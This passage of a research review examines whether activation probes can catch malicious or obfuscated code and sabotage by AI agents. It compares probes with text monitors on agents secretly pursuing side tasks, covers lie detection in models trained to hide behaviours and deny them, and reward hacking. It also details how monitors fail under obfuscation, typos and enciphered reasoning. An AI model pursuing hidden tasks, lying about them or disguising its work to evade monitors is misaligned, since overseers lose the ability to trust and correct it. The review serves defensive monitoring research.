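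Zhu and colleagues then made such changes deliberately. An agent had to produce an input that triggered the vulnerability and crashed the program. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original programs, 49.7% after conventional obfuscation and 36.8% after rewrites that looked like ordinary maintenance. Telling the agent which change the researchers had made raised its success rate by 25.9 percentage points on obfuscated programs, but by only 3.5 points on the ordinary-looking rewrites. The first gain is larger than the average loss from obfuscation, so the researchers presumably measured it on a different set of cases. With four times the budget, the agent still did 19.8 points worse on the ordinary-looking rewrites than on the originals.

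The ordinary-looking rewrites are a particular problem for a defender who plans to flag anything that looks obfuscated, because they contain nothing unusual. But both studies required an agent to find one flaw in a large program. A reviewer that has to judge a single code change has much less to read and might do considerably better.

### When names vanish or mislead

Obfuscation works on language models partly because they rely heavily on names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that had to predict the output of a short program containing a function called binomialCoefficient. The model applied the textbook formula instead of following the code. This shortcut gives the right answer as long as the name is accurate.

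*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how replacing the names in code affects models' summaries of it. Four models summarised Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) before and after the names were replaced, and GPT-4o graded the summaries from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and those of DeepSeek V3, the most robust of the four, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code. Without the original names, it described line by line how the program updated a grid and never mentioned a game.

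On solutions to programming competitions, the same models lost at most about six points. Names in those programs are typically two characters long even before obfuscation, and the algorithms are often well known, so a model can identify them from their structure. A malicious program is probably more like the Python classes. Its individual steps may be ordinary, such as reading a file and opening a network connection, but their combined purpose makes it malicious.

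Le, Pham and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which does not depend on names. Accuracy still fell in most cases. On competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 80.2% to 65.3% with placeholder names and to 56.4% with names that were hard to tell apart. The larger drop may partly reflect confusion between similarly named variables rather than loss of meaning.

Part of the original accuracy came from memory. The researchers gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the answer to the old input. Llama 4 Maverick returned the old answer nine times on the original competition code, five times with the similar-looking names and three times with misleading ones. Familiar names can evidently lead a model to recall an answer instead of working it out.

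Misleading names can lower accuracy more than meaningless ones, at least for small models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave seven small models the same 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked on in an earlier study. The best model, with 7 billion parameters, predicted the output correctly 63.8% of the time on the original code, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading names. The students were less affected, scoring 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%. Flattening the control flow lowered the model's accuracy to 57.0% and the students' to 34.2%. But for Llama 4 Maverick on the competition problems, misleading names were the least harmful kind of renaming.

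A model can also keep a wrong name even when it understands the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore readable code from obfuscated JavaScript programs that still contained incorrect names. In a physics simulation, for example, the force that pushes objects apart was named "attraction". Opus 4.6 kept the wrong names in all 12 runs of one experiment, including runs in which it was told to check each name against the mathematics. In 15 of 17 runs, it put a wrong name in the code and described the operation correctly in the same response, often in a comment beside the name.

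Opus 4.6 did correct such names whenever the original code was readable. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead of a restored one, the wrong names appeared in 20% of runs on the physics program and in none on a route-finding program. The model may have treated restoring code as a kind of translation that should stay faithful to the source. The evidence comes from only two programs and almost entirely from one model, and Guzmán Lorenzo, who designed the tests, also scored the descriptions knowing which names were wrong. But the code and comments contradicted each other so often that biased scoring is unlikely to explain all of the contradictions.

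### Working with protected code and recovering names

Light obfuscation does little to stop a capable model from working with a short program. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short functions into Python, then ran the translations to check whether they worked. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 92.9% of the plain functions and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones, and Qwen3-Coder-30B on 88.3% and 90.5%. The techniques were mild, such as renaming and adding unreachable code, and none involved virtualization. This is also an easier test than recognising malice, because a model can translate a function step by step without understanding its purpose.

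An operator might have a model clean up obfuscated code before reviewing it. In this study, doing so lowered the translation accuracy of six of the seven models, including GPT-4.1, which fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. After the cleanup, GPT-4.1 correctly translated 69.8% of the functions it had previously got right only in plain form, but failed on 8.4% of those it had got right in both plain and obfuscated form. Overall accuracy fell because the second group is far larger. Wen and colleagues call the net effect strongly positive because they subtract one percentage from the other without accounting for group size. The same model cleaned up and translated the code, so a better cleaning tool might change the result.

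Recovering a program's original names is much harder than noticing that they are missing. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested three open-weight models on 51 recent Java projects processed by three obfuscation tools. The best setup identified obfuscated names with an F1 score of 91.56%, but the best rate of exact recovery was 16.42%, compared with an average of 1.86% for four older techniques.

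Exact recovery of names is a strict standard, since a model gets no credit for suggesting getResource for a function originally called getURL, even though that captures most of the meaning. Models recovered the names of data fields most often, at up to 32.93%. Giving them more of the surrounding code did not always help, and restructured control flow hurt performance more than encrypted strings did. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) also found that models detect obfuscation well, and that proprietary models do so better than traditional static tools.

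Work on actual malware shows a similar gap. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) asked models to extract evidence that security teams can act on, such as the addresses a malicious script contacts. Frontier models did well when the evidence was visible but struggled when they had to reconstruct it. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found that language models handled unfamiliar obfuscation in compiled malware better than rule-based tools did. Reasoning models made the code easier to read, but reliably recovering its logic required extra training for that task.

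### What a wrong answer implies about activations

These studies all measured models' outputs, not their activations, so they offer indirect evidence about how a probe on a reviewer model would perform. If a model answers correctly without guessing, its activations must contain the information, although a simple probe may fail to extract it. The activations may also contain the information when the model answers incorrectly.

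The worst case for a probe is when the reviewer doesn't work out what the code does, because the activations may then contain no signal of malice. This may often happen when the models Li and colleagues tested review virtualized C code. A probe could still respond to the code's unusual appearance, but it would then be detecting obfuscation rather than malice.

A probe is more likely to work when the model understands the code but its answer does not show it. Opus 4.6 wrote correct comments beside wrong names, which suggests that such cases exist, because the information behind the comments must have been in the activations at some point. But it may not have been there when the model wrote the wrong name, so a probe that reads only the tokens of the name might miss it.

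A reasoning model reviewing obfuscated code may need to write out many steps before it can tell what the program does. A probe that reads only the activations from the model's first pass over the code would run before that reasoning had happened. Waiting for the reasoning would give the probe more to read, but would remove much of its speed advantage. An agent searching a large program can also fail by never opening the relevant file, so the probe would have no activations from that code to read.

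## Probes compared with output-based checks on code

Testing whether a probe beats an output-based check requires running both on the same code. Two studies from 2026 come closest to doing this. Wiryadi compared a probe on a reviewer model with the reviewer's own answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes on AI agents with language models that read the agents' actions. The probes did better in both studies, but the size of their lead depended heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. Neither comparison used obfuscated code, so the results show only how probes compare when nobody has tried to disguise the code.

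### A reviewer's activations and its answers

Wiryadi trained one probe per reviewer model on pairs of Python functions, one with a known flaw and the other with that flaw fixed. The training pairs covered four types of flaw, including SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The test used 234 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. Developers had fixed 147 of these by changing a single function, and those cases give the cleanest comparison. No project appeared in both the training and the test data.

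For the output-based check, Wiryadi asked the same model whether a function contained a vulnerability, using three kinds of prompt: one with no examples, one with a few worked examples, and one that requested step-by-step reasoning first. Wiryadi took the model's answer both as the word it wrote, "yes" or "no", and as the probability it gave to "yes" as against "no". The probability is a finer measure, but using it requires access to the model's output probabilities.

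This table gives the share of the 147 pairs in which each method scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one. Guessing would give 50%. The three prompting columns use the probability of "yes" as the score.

| Reviewer model | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples | No examples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | 53.1% | 45.6% | 48.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 55.5% | 56.5% | 49.0% | 66.2% |
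| Llama-3.1 8B | 56.2% | 49.3% | 50.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.8% | 44.5% | 43.8% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 44.7% | 35.4% | 33.6% | 60.8% |

The probe is ahead in all 15 comparisons, but its lead over step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant for only one of the five models. With 147 pairs, each of the probe's figures is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

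The written answers did much worse. The models gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs and were right about both in only 1% to 13%. The yes-or-no format accounts for some of this, because a model that assigns one version a 60% chance of being vulnerable and the other 55% will write "yes" twice, even though it ranks them correctly. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 would have been a fairer test of what the model can express in words.

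The probe also had the advantage of training on the labelled pairs, while the prompted model saw at most a few examples. Wiryadi did not test a reviewer fine-tuned on the same pairs, which would be a more natural comparison. The reviewers were also small, with at most 33 billion parameters. Tian, Yu and colleagues' agent running Claude Opus 5.5 found all 40 known vulnerabilities in undisguised JavaScript applications, a different and much harder task. A company that can afford to have such a model review everything probably has little use for a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model, except to decide what to review first.

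### From a ranking to an alarm

A reviewer usually sees only one version of a function, so a monitor needs a threshold that works without a corrected version for comparison. With a fixed threshold, the probes were 72% to 77% accurate on new functions with the four types of flaw from training, compared with 49% to 52% for the written answers. If the errors are split evenly, the probes would flag about a quarter of the harmless functions. Wiryadi reports only the rankings for unfamiliar types of flaw and describes a calibrated threshold as the main step still needed before deployment.

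The paired test is a reasonable model of one realistic job, reviewing edits to an existing function. The reviewer has the old version too, and could flag any edit that raises the probe's score. But Wiryadi's pairs are all security fixes, and most edits have nothing to do with security. How often a harmless edit would raise the score is unknown.

The probes may not work outside Python. In preliminary runs, they scored at chance on types of flaw that occur mostly in C and C++, and Wiryadi could not tell whether the cause was the language, the small samples or the types of flaw. An earlier study, *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025), does not settle this, because its probes, trained on the activations of two models reading C and C++ code, predicted simple features of the code, such as its number of lines. The researchers used them to decide how many layers of a model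 they could remove and to estimate how well it would detect vulnerabilities after fine-tuning. The study's best accuracy at naming vulnerabilities, 86.9%, came from fine-tuned models, not probes.

### Asking the writer a question

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probes to the model doing the work, but did not train them on sabotage. Their training dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), consists of 163,016 transcripts, each labeled by whether the model's last reply contains a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model believes to be false. Half of the replies contain one.

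Labelling such data is difficult because it requires knowing what the model believes. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by using replies that contradict a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the transcript. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an answer. They paired both honest and dishonest conversations with both honest and dishonest answers, so that the probe could not just learn to respond to the word "yes". A check with Claude Fable 5 suggested that fewer than 1% of the labels were wrong. However, the data is largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning by the model.

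To turn a lie detector into a sabotage monitor, the researchers ask the agent about its actions. After each action, they add a question to a copy of the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They also fill in the agent's answer themselves, once with "No." and once with "Yes." If the agent has been working on a hidden task, "No." is the lie. If it has not, "Yes." is. The probe scores both copies, and the monitor uses the difference, called the contrast score:

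contrast = score("No.") − score("Yes.")

A high contrast score means the denial looks more like a lie than the confession does. Taking the difference removes the effect of anything that affects both copies equally. For example, if security jargon in a transcript raises both scores by 2, the contrast score stays the same.

Unlike a monitor that scores tokens as the model writes them, the probe reads the activations at the question and the answer, when the model is in effect looking back over the transcript. For two of the three largest agents in the study, the standard chat format has also deleted the agent's earlier reasoning by this point, so the model has to recognise what it did from its instructions and visible actions. Any plain code the agent wrote is still in the transcript, but if the agent disguised its code from the start, the model would have to understand the disguised code, much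 as a reviewer would.

Of the four kinds of probe tested, two read a single token and average the results of separate probes on six layers. The other two, EFC and axial, combine all six layers and every token of the question and answer.

### Probes and text monitors on agents

The tests used two collections of tasks. In SHADE-Arena, each agent worked through each of 14 scenarios 50 times, 25 times honestly and 25 times with instructions to also complete a hidden side task. BashArena consists of system administration and programming tasks. Each agent did 628 of them once honestly and once with each of four side tasks. Honest work in BashArena often requires actions that resemble the side tasks, which makes false alarms more likely.

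The text monitors were language models that read the user's request and the agent's actions so far and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They did not have access to the agent's reasoning or its hidden instructions. The best probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the best text monitor on both SHADE-Arena (98.7% against 97.7%) and BashArena (98.0% against 97.6%).

The differences were much larger at a 1% false positive rate. In this table, recall is the share of steps after the agent began its side task, including the first, that a detector flagged. A self-monitor is the agent's own model reading the transcript as text. The SHADE-Arena probe figures are for the best of the four probes on each agent, and the BashArena probe figures are for EFC.

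| Tasks | Agent | Probe | Self-monitor | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 30.2% | none | none |
| SHADE-Arena | Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 22.4% | none | none |
| SHADE-Arena | Kimi K3 | 64.5% | below 64.5% | none | 65.1% |
| BashArena | Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 42% | 35% | none |
| BashArena | Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | none | 51% | none |
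| BashArena | Kimi K3 | 92% | 76% | 48% | none |

"None" means that no threshold kept the monitor's false positive rate at or below 1% while still flagging anything. This often happened with the commercial monitors because their providers' safety filters blocked many of the requests. On SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the Qwen agent's bad steps and about 5% of its harmless ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a refusal as the highest possible suspicion, which is sensible because refusals were much more common on bad steps. But under this rule, a monitor that refuses 5% of harmless steps cannot flag anything while keeping its false positive rate at or below 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol also gave many harmless steps the maximum score of 100, and no threshold can separate these from bad steps with the same score.

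The commercial models may still have been able to recognise the sabotage. A laboratory might get considerably better results from a text monitor if it ran its own model without such filters and asked it for finer distinctions.

The ranking also changes with the false positive rate. At a 5% false positive rate on SHADE-Arena, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 88.9% of the bad steps by Nemotron-3 Ultra, while the best probe flagged 78.9%. On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 92.0% and the best probe 89.2%. On the Qwen agent, the probe still led GPT-6.1 Sol, 93.6% to 77.0%. An operator who expects sabotage to be rare will care more about the 1% figures.

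### Choices made after seeing the results

An operator who had to choose a probe in advance would probably not match the probes' figures for SHADE-Arena, because the best kind of probe differed from agent to agent. On Kimi K3, the four probes' recall ranged from 16.4% to 64.5%, and EFC was the best. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, a simple linear probe was the best, and EFC's recall was only 29.1%.

The wording of the question also mattered. The researchers compared three questions on the test transcripts and, for BashArena, chose "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" because a more general question caused too many false alarms. On the Qwen agent, the specific question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. The probe led Claude Haiku 5.5 by only 0.004 on that agent, so it would probably have scored below Haiku with the general question.

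This makes the results somewhat optimistic, as does the fact that the researchers set every detector's threshold on the test data. They did set thresholds in advance for some tests outside the agent settings. In one, they used a hint to press a model to change an answer it believed, and they set the threshold on honest FIBS examples, with a target of 5% false positives. On the larger models, the axial probe's actual false positive rate was between 0% and 7%, and it caught 53% to 97% of the lies. On the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of the honest answers. Thresholds can therefore carry over to new material on capable models, at least for short questions and answers.

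### The effect of the instructions

The probe has an advantage over the text monitors because the agent's hidden instructions, which describe the side task, are still in the agent's context when the probe takes its reading. The model therefore has the information to identify exactly which actions are part of the side task, while a text monitor has to infer this from the actions.

If the probe were detecting only the presence of the instructions, however, it would do much worse than it did. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the steps before an agent began its side task as harmless, even though the instructions were already there. For the Qwen agent on BashArena, 56,084 of the 104,756 harmless steps were of this kind, or about 54%. A probe that responded only to the instructions would give these steps the same scores as the bad ones. It would rank a bad step correctly against the other 46%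 and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of

0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73

The measured value was about 0.98, so the probe must also respond to what the agent has done. But it may do this partly by comparing the agent's actions with the written description of the side task, and there would be no such description if an agent acted on its own initiative.

The agents were told to be subtle but did not have to obfuscate any code, and some were not very subtle. Each BashArena side task had 628 episodes, and the Qwen agent used phrases such as "side task" or "penetration test" in its visible text or commands in 125 to 423 of them, depending on the task. Kimi K3 did so in only 8 to 24. Such phrases would help a text monitor and could also help the probe.

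### Probes for reward hacking

Jiang and colleagues' probes for cheating on coding tests most closely resemble these monitors, because the agents in that study learned to cheat without being told to. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2026, one by Taufeeque and co-authors and one by Bergen and co-authors, as signs that probes are promising for detecting reward hacking in coding environments.

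In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested a monitor on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. Then they trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at once. To test the classifier, they fine-tuned more copies on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking.

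The monitor's score rose with the share of reward hacking in the training data for all three models, though less smoothly for Qwen. Its F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.96 on the copies trained on any reward hacking. But Wilhelm and colleagues treated GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the truth, so every disagreement counts as an error by the monitor, even where the monitor was right. Such a test can show that a probe does nearly as well as an output-based check, but not that it does better.

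The classifier may also partly detect traces of the fine-tuning, because its training labels recorded which copy had produced the activations, not which answers were hacks. An operator who already knows that a model has been fine-tuned on bad data gains little from detecting those traces.

The study's timing results are more useful for designing a monitor. In the Llama model, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in the Qwen model it grew towards the end. A monitor that read only the beginning of a response would therefore suit Llama much better than Qwen. The main experiments did not involve disguised code, and the data covers mostly everyday requests.

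### Conflicting results on lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues' approach depends on detecting lies, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had found shortly before, in *Did you lie?*, that probes did this badly in models trained to lie. They tested four lie detectors. Two were activation probes, one of which read a statement directly, while the other, called DYL, read the model's answer to the question "did you lie?" The third used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and reply.

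When prompts told a model to lie, all four detectors worked fairly well, and they tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. The table shows the change for the three detectors that did not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of honest statements correctly not flagged, so guessing gives 0.50.

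| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the model's reasoning revealed what it believed. This selection favors a detector that reads the reasoning. The text monitors in the agent tests did not have this information.

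The table also shows how much a probe's performance depends on its threshold. The probe on the statement still ranked lies above honest statements 75% of the time, but its flags were hardly better than guessing because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary conversations, which did not suit the new material. They found a similar weakness in an influential earlier study, which had reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the study's code set the threshold, the recall was 73.2%.

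Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on seven of these fine-tuned models. The axial probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for DYL. The axial probe's design explains at least 0.09 of the difference, since simple linear probes trained on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The rest could come from the larger and more varied training data or from differences in the questions. The researchers did not separate these two effects. Both studies' results may therefore be correct for the probes they tested.

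The improvement is less impressive at a low false positive rate. In a version of the test that added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and removed the model's reasoning, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies at a 2% false positive rate. Using the model's own probability of answering "no" to the question caught 39%, so the probe added almost nothing in this test. On the agents' side tasks, however, the best probes clearly beat this kind of self-report at a 1% false positive rate.

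### What the model believes

A lie detector can only find statements that the model believes to be false. A model that learned to say the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe it or have learned the phrase as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed their trained statements were false, so a probe that doesn't flag those statements as lies may be correct.

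Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their models to do badly on maths questions in English and to deny this. The axial probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model's denials, but this rose to 0.93 when they put an example of its own behaviour earlier in the conversation. Their explanation is that the model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal until it saw the evidence.

They also trained a model to recommend a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. A line in the system prompt identified the type of user. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial. This is arguably correct, because the model has no hidden goal in that setting. But an auditor who questions a model in the wrong setting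 could learn nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. A large sabotage project might create the same problem if an agent divided it among several others without revealing the purpose of each part.

Researchers sometimes remove this problem from their tests on purpose. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, kept only examples where the model knew the right answer. They tested how well probes for spam and dishonesty learn when real misbehaviour is rare, as confirmed sabotage is. With 1 to 10 bad examples, adding hundreds or thousands of harmless ones raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with using equal numbers. Adding up to twice as many bad examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probe worse, apparently because it began to learn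 the style of the generated text. Sabotaged code from a single generator could mislead a probe in the same way that malware from a few packers misled Aghakhani and colleagues' classifiers.

Filtering out what the model does not know is a fair way to study probes, but an operator cannot do it. Let k be the share of bad cases that the model recognises as bad, r the probe's recall on those cases, and f the rate at which it flags the others. Its overall recall is then

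k·r + (1 − k)·f

If f is close to the false positive rate, the probe's overall recall depends mostly on k. Suppose r is 80% and f is 1%. If the reviewer recognises 90% of malicious programs, overall recall is about 72%. If obfuscation reduces that share to 30%, recall falls to about 25%, even though the probe still catches 80% of the malicious programs the reviewer recognises.

For a writer model, k should be close to 1 for deliberate sabotage, no matter how someone disguises the code afterwards, but it may be low for unintended vulnerabilities.

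## Whether changes in surface form disturb activations

A probe can miss a disguised program even if the model represents what the program does, because the disguise also changes the activations. No published study appears to have tested an activation monitor for malicious code on obfuscated versions of that code. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the form of a text or program without changing its meaning, then measured the effect on the activations or on a probe's score.

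### What a probe would have to ignore

If a disguise changes a token's activations from x to x′, the score of a linear probe changes by

w·(x′ − x)

The effect on the score therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Even a large change does not affect the score if it is perpendicular to w, but a small change along w can move a program across the threshold.

As a simplified example, suppose one number in the activations tracks harmful purpose and another tracks suspicious vocabulary. In the training data, these numbers are 2 and 4 for malicious programs and 0 and 0 for harmless ones. A probe that adds them gives malicious programs a score of 6 and harmless ones 0, so a threshold of 3 separates them perfectly. If someone gives a malicious program neutral names, the vocabulary number drops to 0 and the score drops to 2, so the monitor misses the program even though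 the model still represents its purpose.

A probe that used only the purpose number would have caught the obfuscated code. But the training data gives no reason to prefer that probe, since both probes classify it without error and vocabulary separates the two groups more widely than purpose. Training on examples in which vocabulary and purpose vary independently would make the probe rely more on the purpose number. This would not help if the model no longer recognised the code's purpose, because the purpose number would then drop to 0 as well.

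A useful probe responds to changes in a program's behaviour but not to changes in its form alone. Ignoring form is not enough, because a probe that gave every program the same score would also be unaffected by obfuscation.

### Typing errors

The most detailed measurements concern ordinary typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 168,440 messages from 29 datasets to train and test a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe separated malicious requests, such as scams and attempts to override the model's instructions, from harmless ones by reading only the token that ends the user's message.

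The researchers then added about three slips to each message, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's recall on malicious messages fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, and a new threshold alone could not undo the loss. AUROC barely moved, from 99.80% to 99.25%.

The errors rarely changed how the language models interpreted requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared three models' replies to clean and altered messages, and judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs. These pairs included a harsher test with a typo in every second word.

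At the mistyped token, the activations turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while their length stayed about the same. Turning a vector of length R by an angle θ moves it by 2R sin(θ/2), or about 0.85R for a 50° turn. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different messages were about 35° apart. Less than 15% of the disturbance was left about ten tokens later.

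A typo probably changes activations most at the mistyped token because the model computes them from the wrong token. Activations at later tokens start from the right token, and the typo affects them only through attention to earlier text, where it is one of many influences. A probe that reads the last token is therefore most affected by errors near the end of the message. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated the activations at the last token by 4.7°, while changing the final question mark to a full stop rotated them by 7.9°.

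A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe, so more computation at that token did not help. Reading more tokens helped a great deal, but the best way to combine them depended on where the errors were. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Errors mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
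|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, by maximum | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message was the most robust method when the errors were in one place, but by far the worst when they were spread throughout, because it could not give the altered tokens less weight. Renaming variables resembles the second case, since a new name appears wherever the program uses the variable. Most of the code probes in earlier sections pool by taking a maximum or something close to it, a method that lost about four points here.

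### Training on errors and reading later

David and colleagues tried two repairs that kept the single-token probe. One was to retrain it on messages with random combinations of similar errors, which raised recall on the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8% without lowering it on clean ones. The retrained probe's recall was still 3.7 points lower on altered messages than on clean ones.

The other repair relied on the fact that the disturbance fades. The researchers appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to each message, trained the probe to read the end of that text, and then discarded the text so that it could not affect the model's reply. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points (99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on altered ones). With this method, a developer does not have to guess which errors users will make. However, the researchers tested both repairs on errors near the end of the message,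 and a later reading position would probably help less when a disguise affects the whole input.

Unfamiliar messages worsened the probes' performance far more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues kept whole datasets out of the training data, the AUROC of their five kinds of probe fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without added errors. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both kinds of message, the single-token probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 38.9%, and the added text raised it to 47.2%. A monitor that tolerates changes in spelling can therefore still fail on a kind of attack it has not seen.

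### Renamed variables in code

In the closest test on code, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise the role that a variable plays in a program. The eleven roles include counting through a loop, adding up a total, and keeping the best value found so far. A role depends on how the variable's value changes, not on its name. The probes read the activations of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

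Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. A classifier that saw only the variable's name fell from 60% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The probes had evidently learned much more than names. But the researchers renamed only that variable and left the other names and the comments as they were, while a tool that replaces every name removes many more clues.

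Vasson and colleagues also edited programs so that the variable no longer had its original role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, however, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. A monitor for malicious code that made this error would flag a program even after someone had removed the harmful part, and a test that only renamed variables would not reveal the problem.

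The results again depended on where the probes read the activations. At the variable's own name, the probes ranked the original above the edited version in 50% to 59% of pairs, hardly better than guessing, compared with 79% to 92% at the end of the statement. When the model reaches a name on the left of an assignment, it has not yet processed the expression that determines the variable's role.

The results also varied widely by programming language. For variables that count through a sequence, AUROC was 97% in Python and 68% in JavaScript, although the training data included both. The programs in the two languages used these variables differently, which may explain part of the gap.

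### Training on rewritten programs

Training on altered messages recovered about 70% of the recall lost to typing errors, but a similar approach made almost no difference in a study of code. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in the activations that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They inserted one bug into each correct solution and subtracted the average activations of the buggy programs from those of the correct ones. To make another training set, they added versions of the buggy programs that a language model had rewritten without changing their behaviour, keeping only those that failed their tests in the same way as before.

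On BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the direction scored 83.3% on new pairs of the same kind, and 81.7% when the training data included the rewritten programs. The researchers then used the direction to pick the one correct program out of four candidates, where the incorrect ones were independent attempts at the task rather than damaged copies of the solution. It succeeded 19.6% of the time, and 19.0% with the rewritten programs, while guessing would give 25%. A direction trained on independent attempts succeeded 56.7% of the time. On HumanEval, an easier collection, the two directions were much closer, at 47.6% and 52.8%.

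Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a lack of variety in form was not the main problem with the training data. Their direction had learned to tell a program from a damaged copy of itself, which is a different task from judging a program that someone else wrote. The choice of layer was also part of the problem. Choosing it with the benchmark's own candidates raised the success rate from 19.6% to 32.9%. The rewritten programs may have helped less than they could have because they were all buggy, while the correct programs kept their original form. Form and correctness were therefore correlated in the training data.

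A malware probe trained on many disguised copies of a few programs could have the same weakness.

### Encoded text

A model that writes disguised text directly may keep something close to the plain version in its activations. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and to answer in ordinary English. They then examined its activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, choosing the next word, to an earlier layer. This roughly shows which word that layer's activations are closest to.

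In the middle-to-late layers, the closest word was often the English translation of the word the model was about to write in cipher. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. A small language model could reconstruct much of the reasoning from these words without knowing the cipher. This is encouraging for monitoring a model that writes obfuscated code from the start, because the meaning was easy to read inside the model even though the text concealed it.

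However, Fang and Marks trained the model on translations of reasoning it had originally produced in English, and they point out that this may have preserved its English representations. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning might not keep them. Their main result also comes from the logit lens, not a trained monitor. By contrast, Frank (2026) found in *How Alignment Routes* that a probe's score fell on enciphered input in three models, though the finding covers only one cipher. A model reading unfamiliar encoded text may never connect it to ordinary words, because it lacks the thousands of examples that a model trained to write in a cipher has had.

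### Information outside the probe's direction

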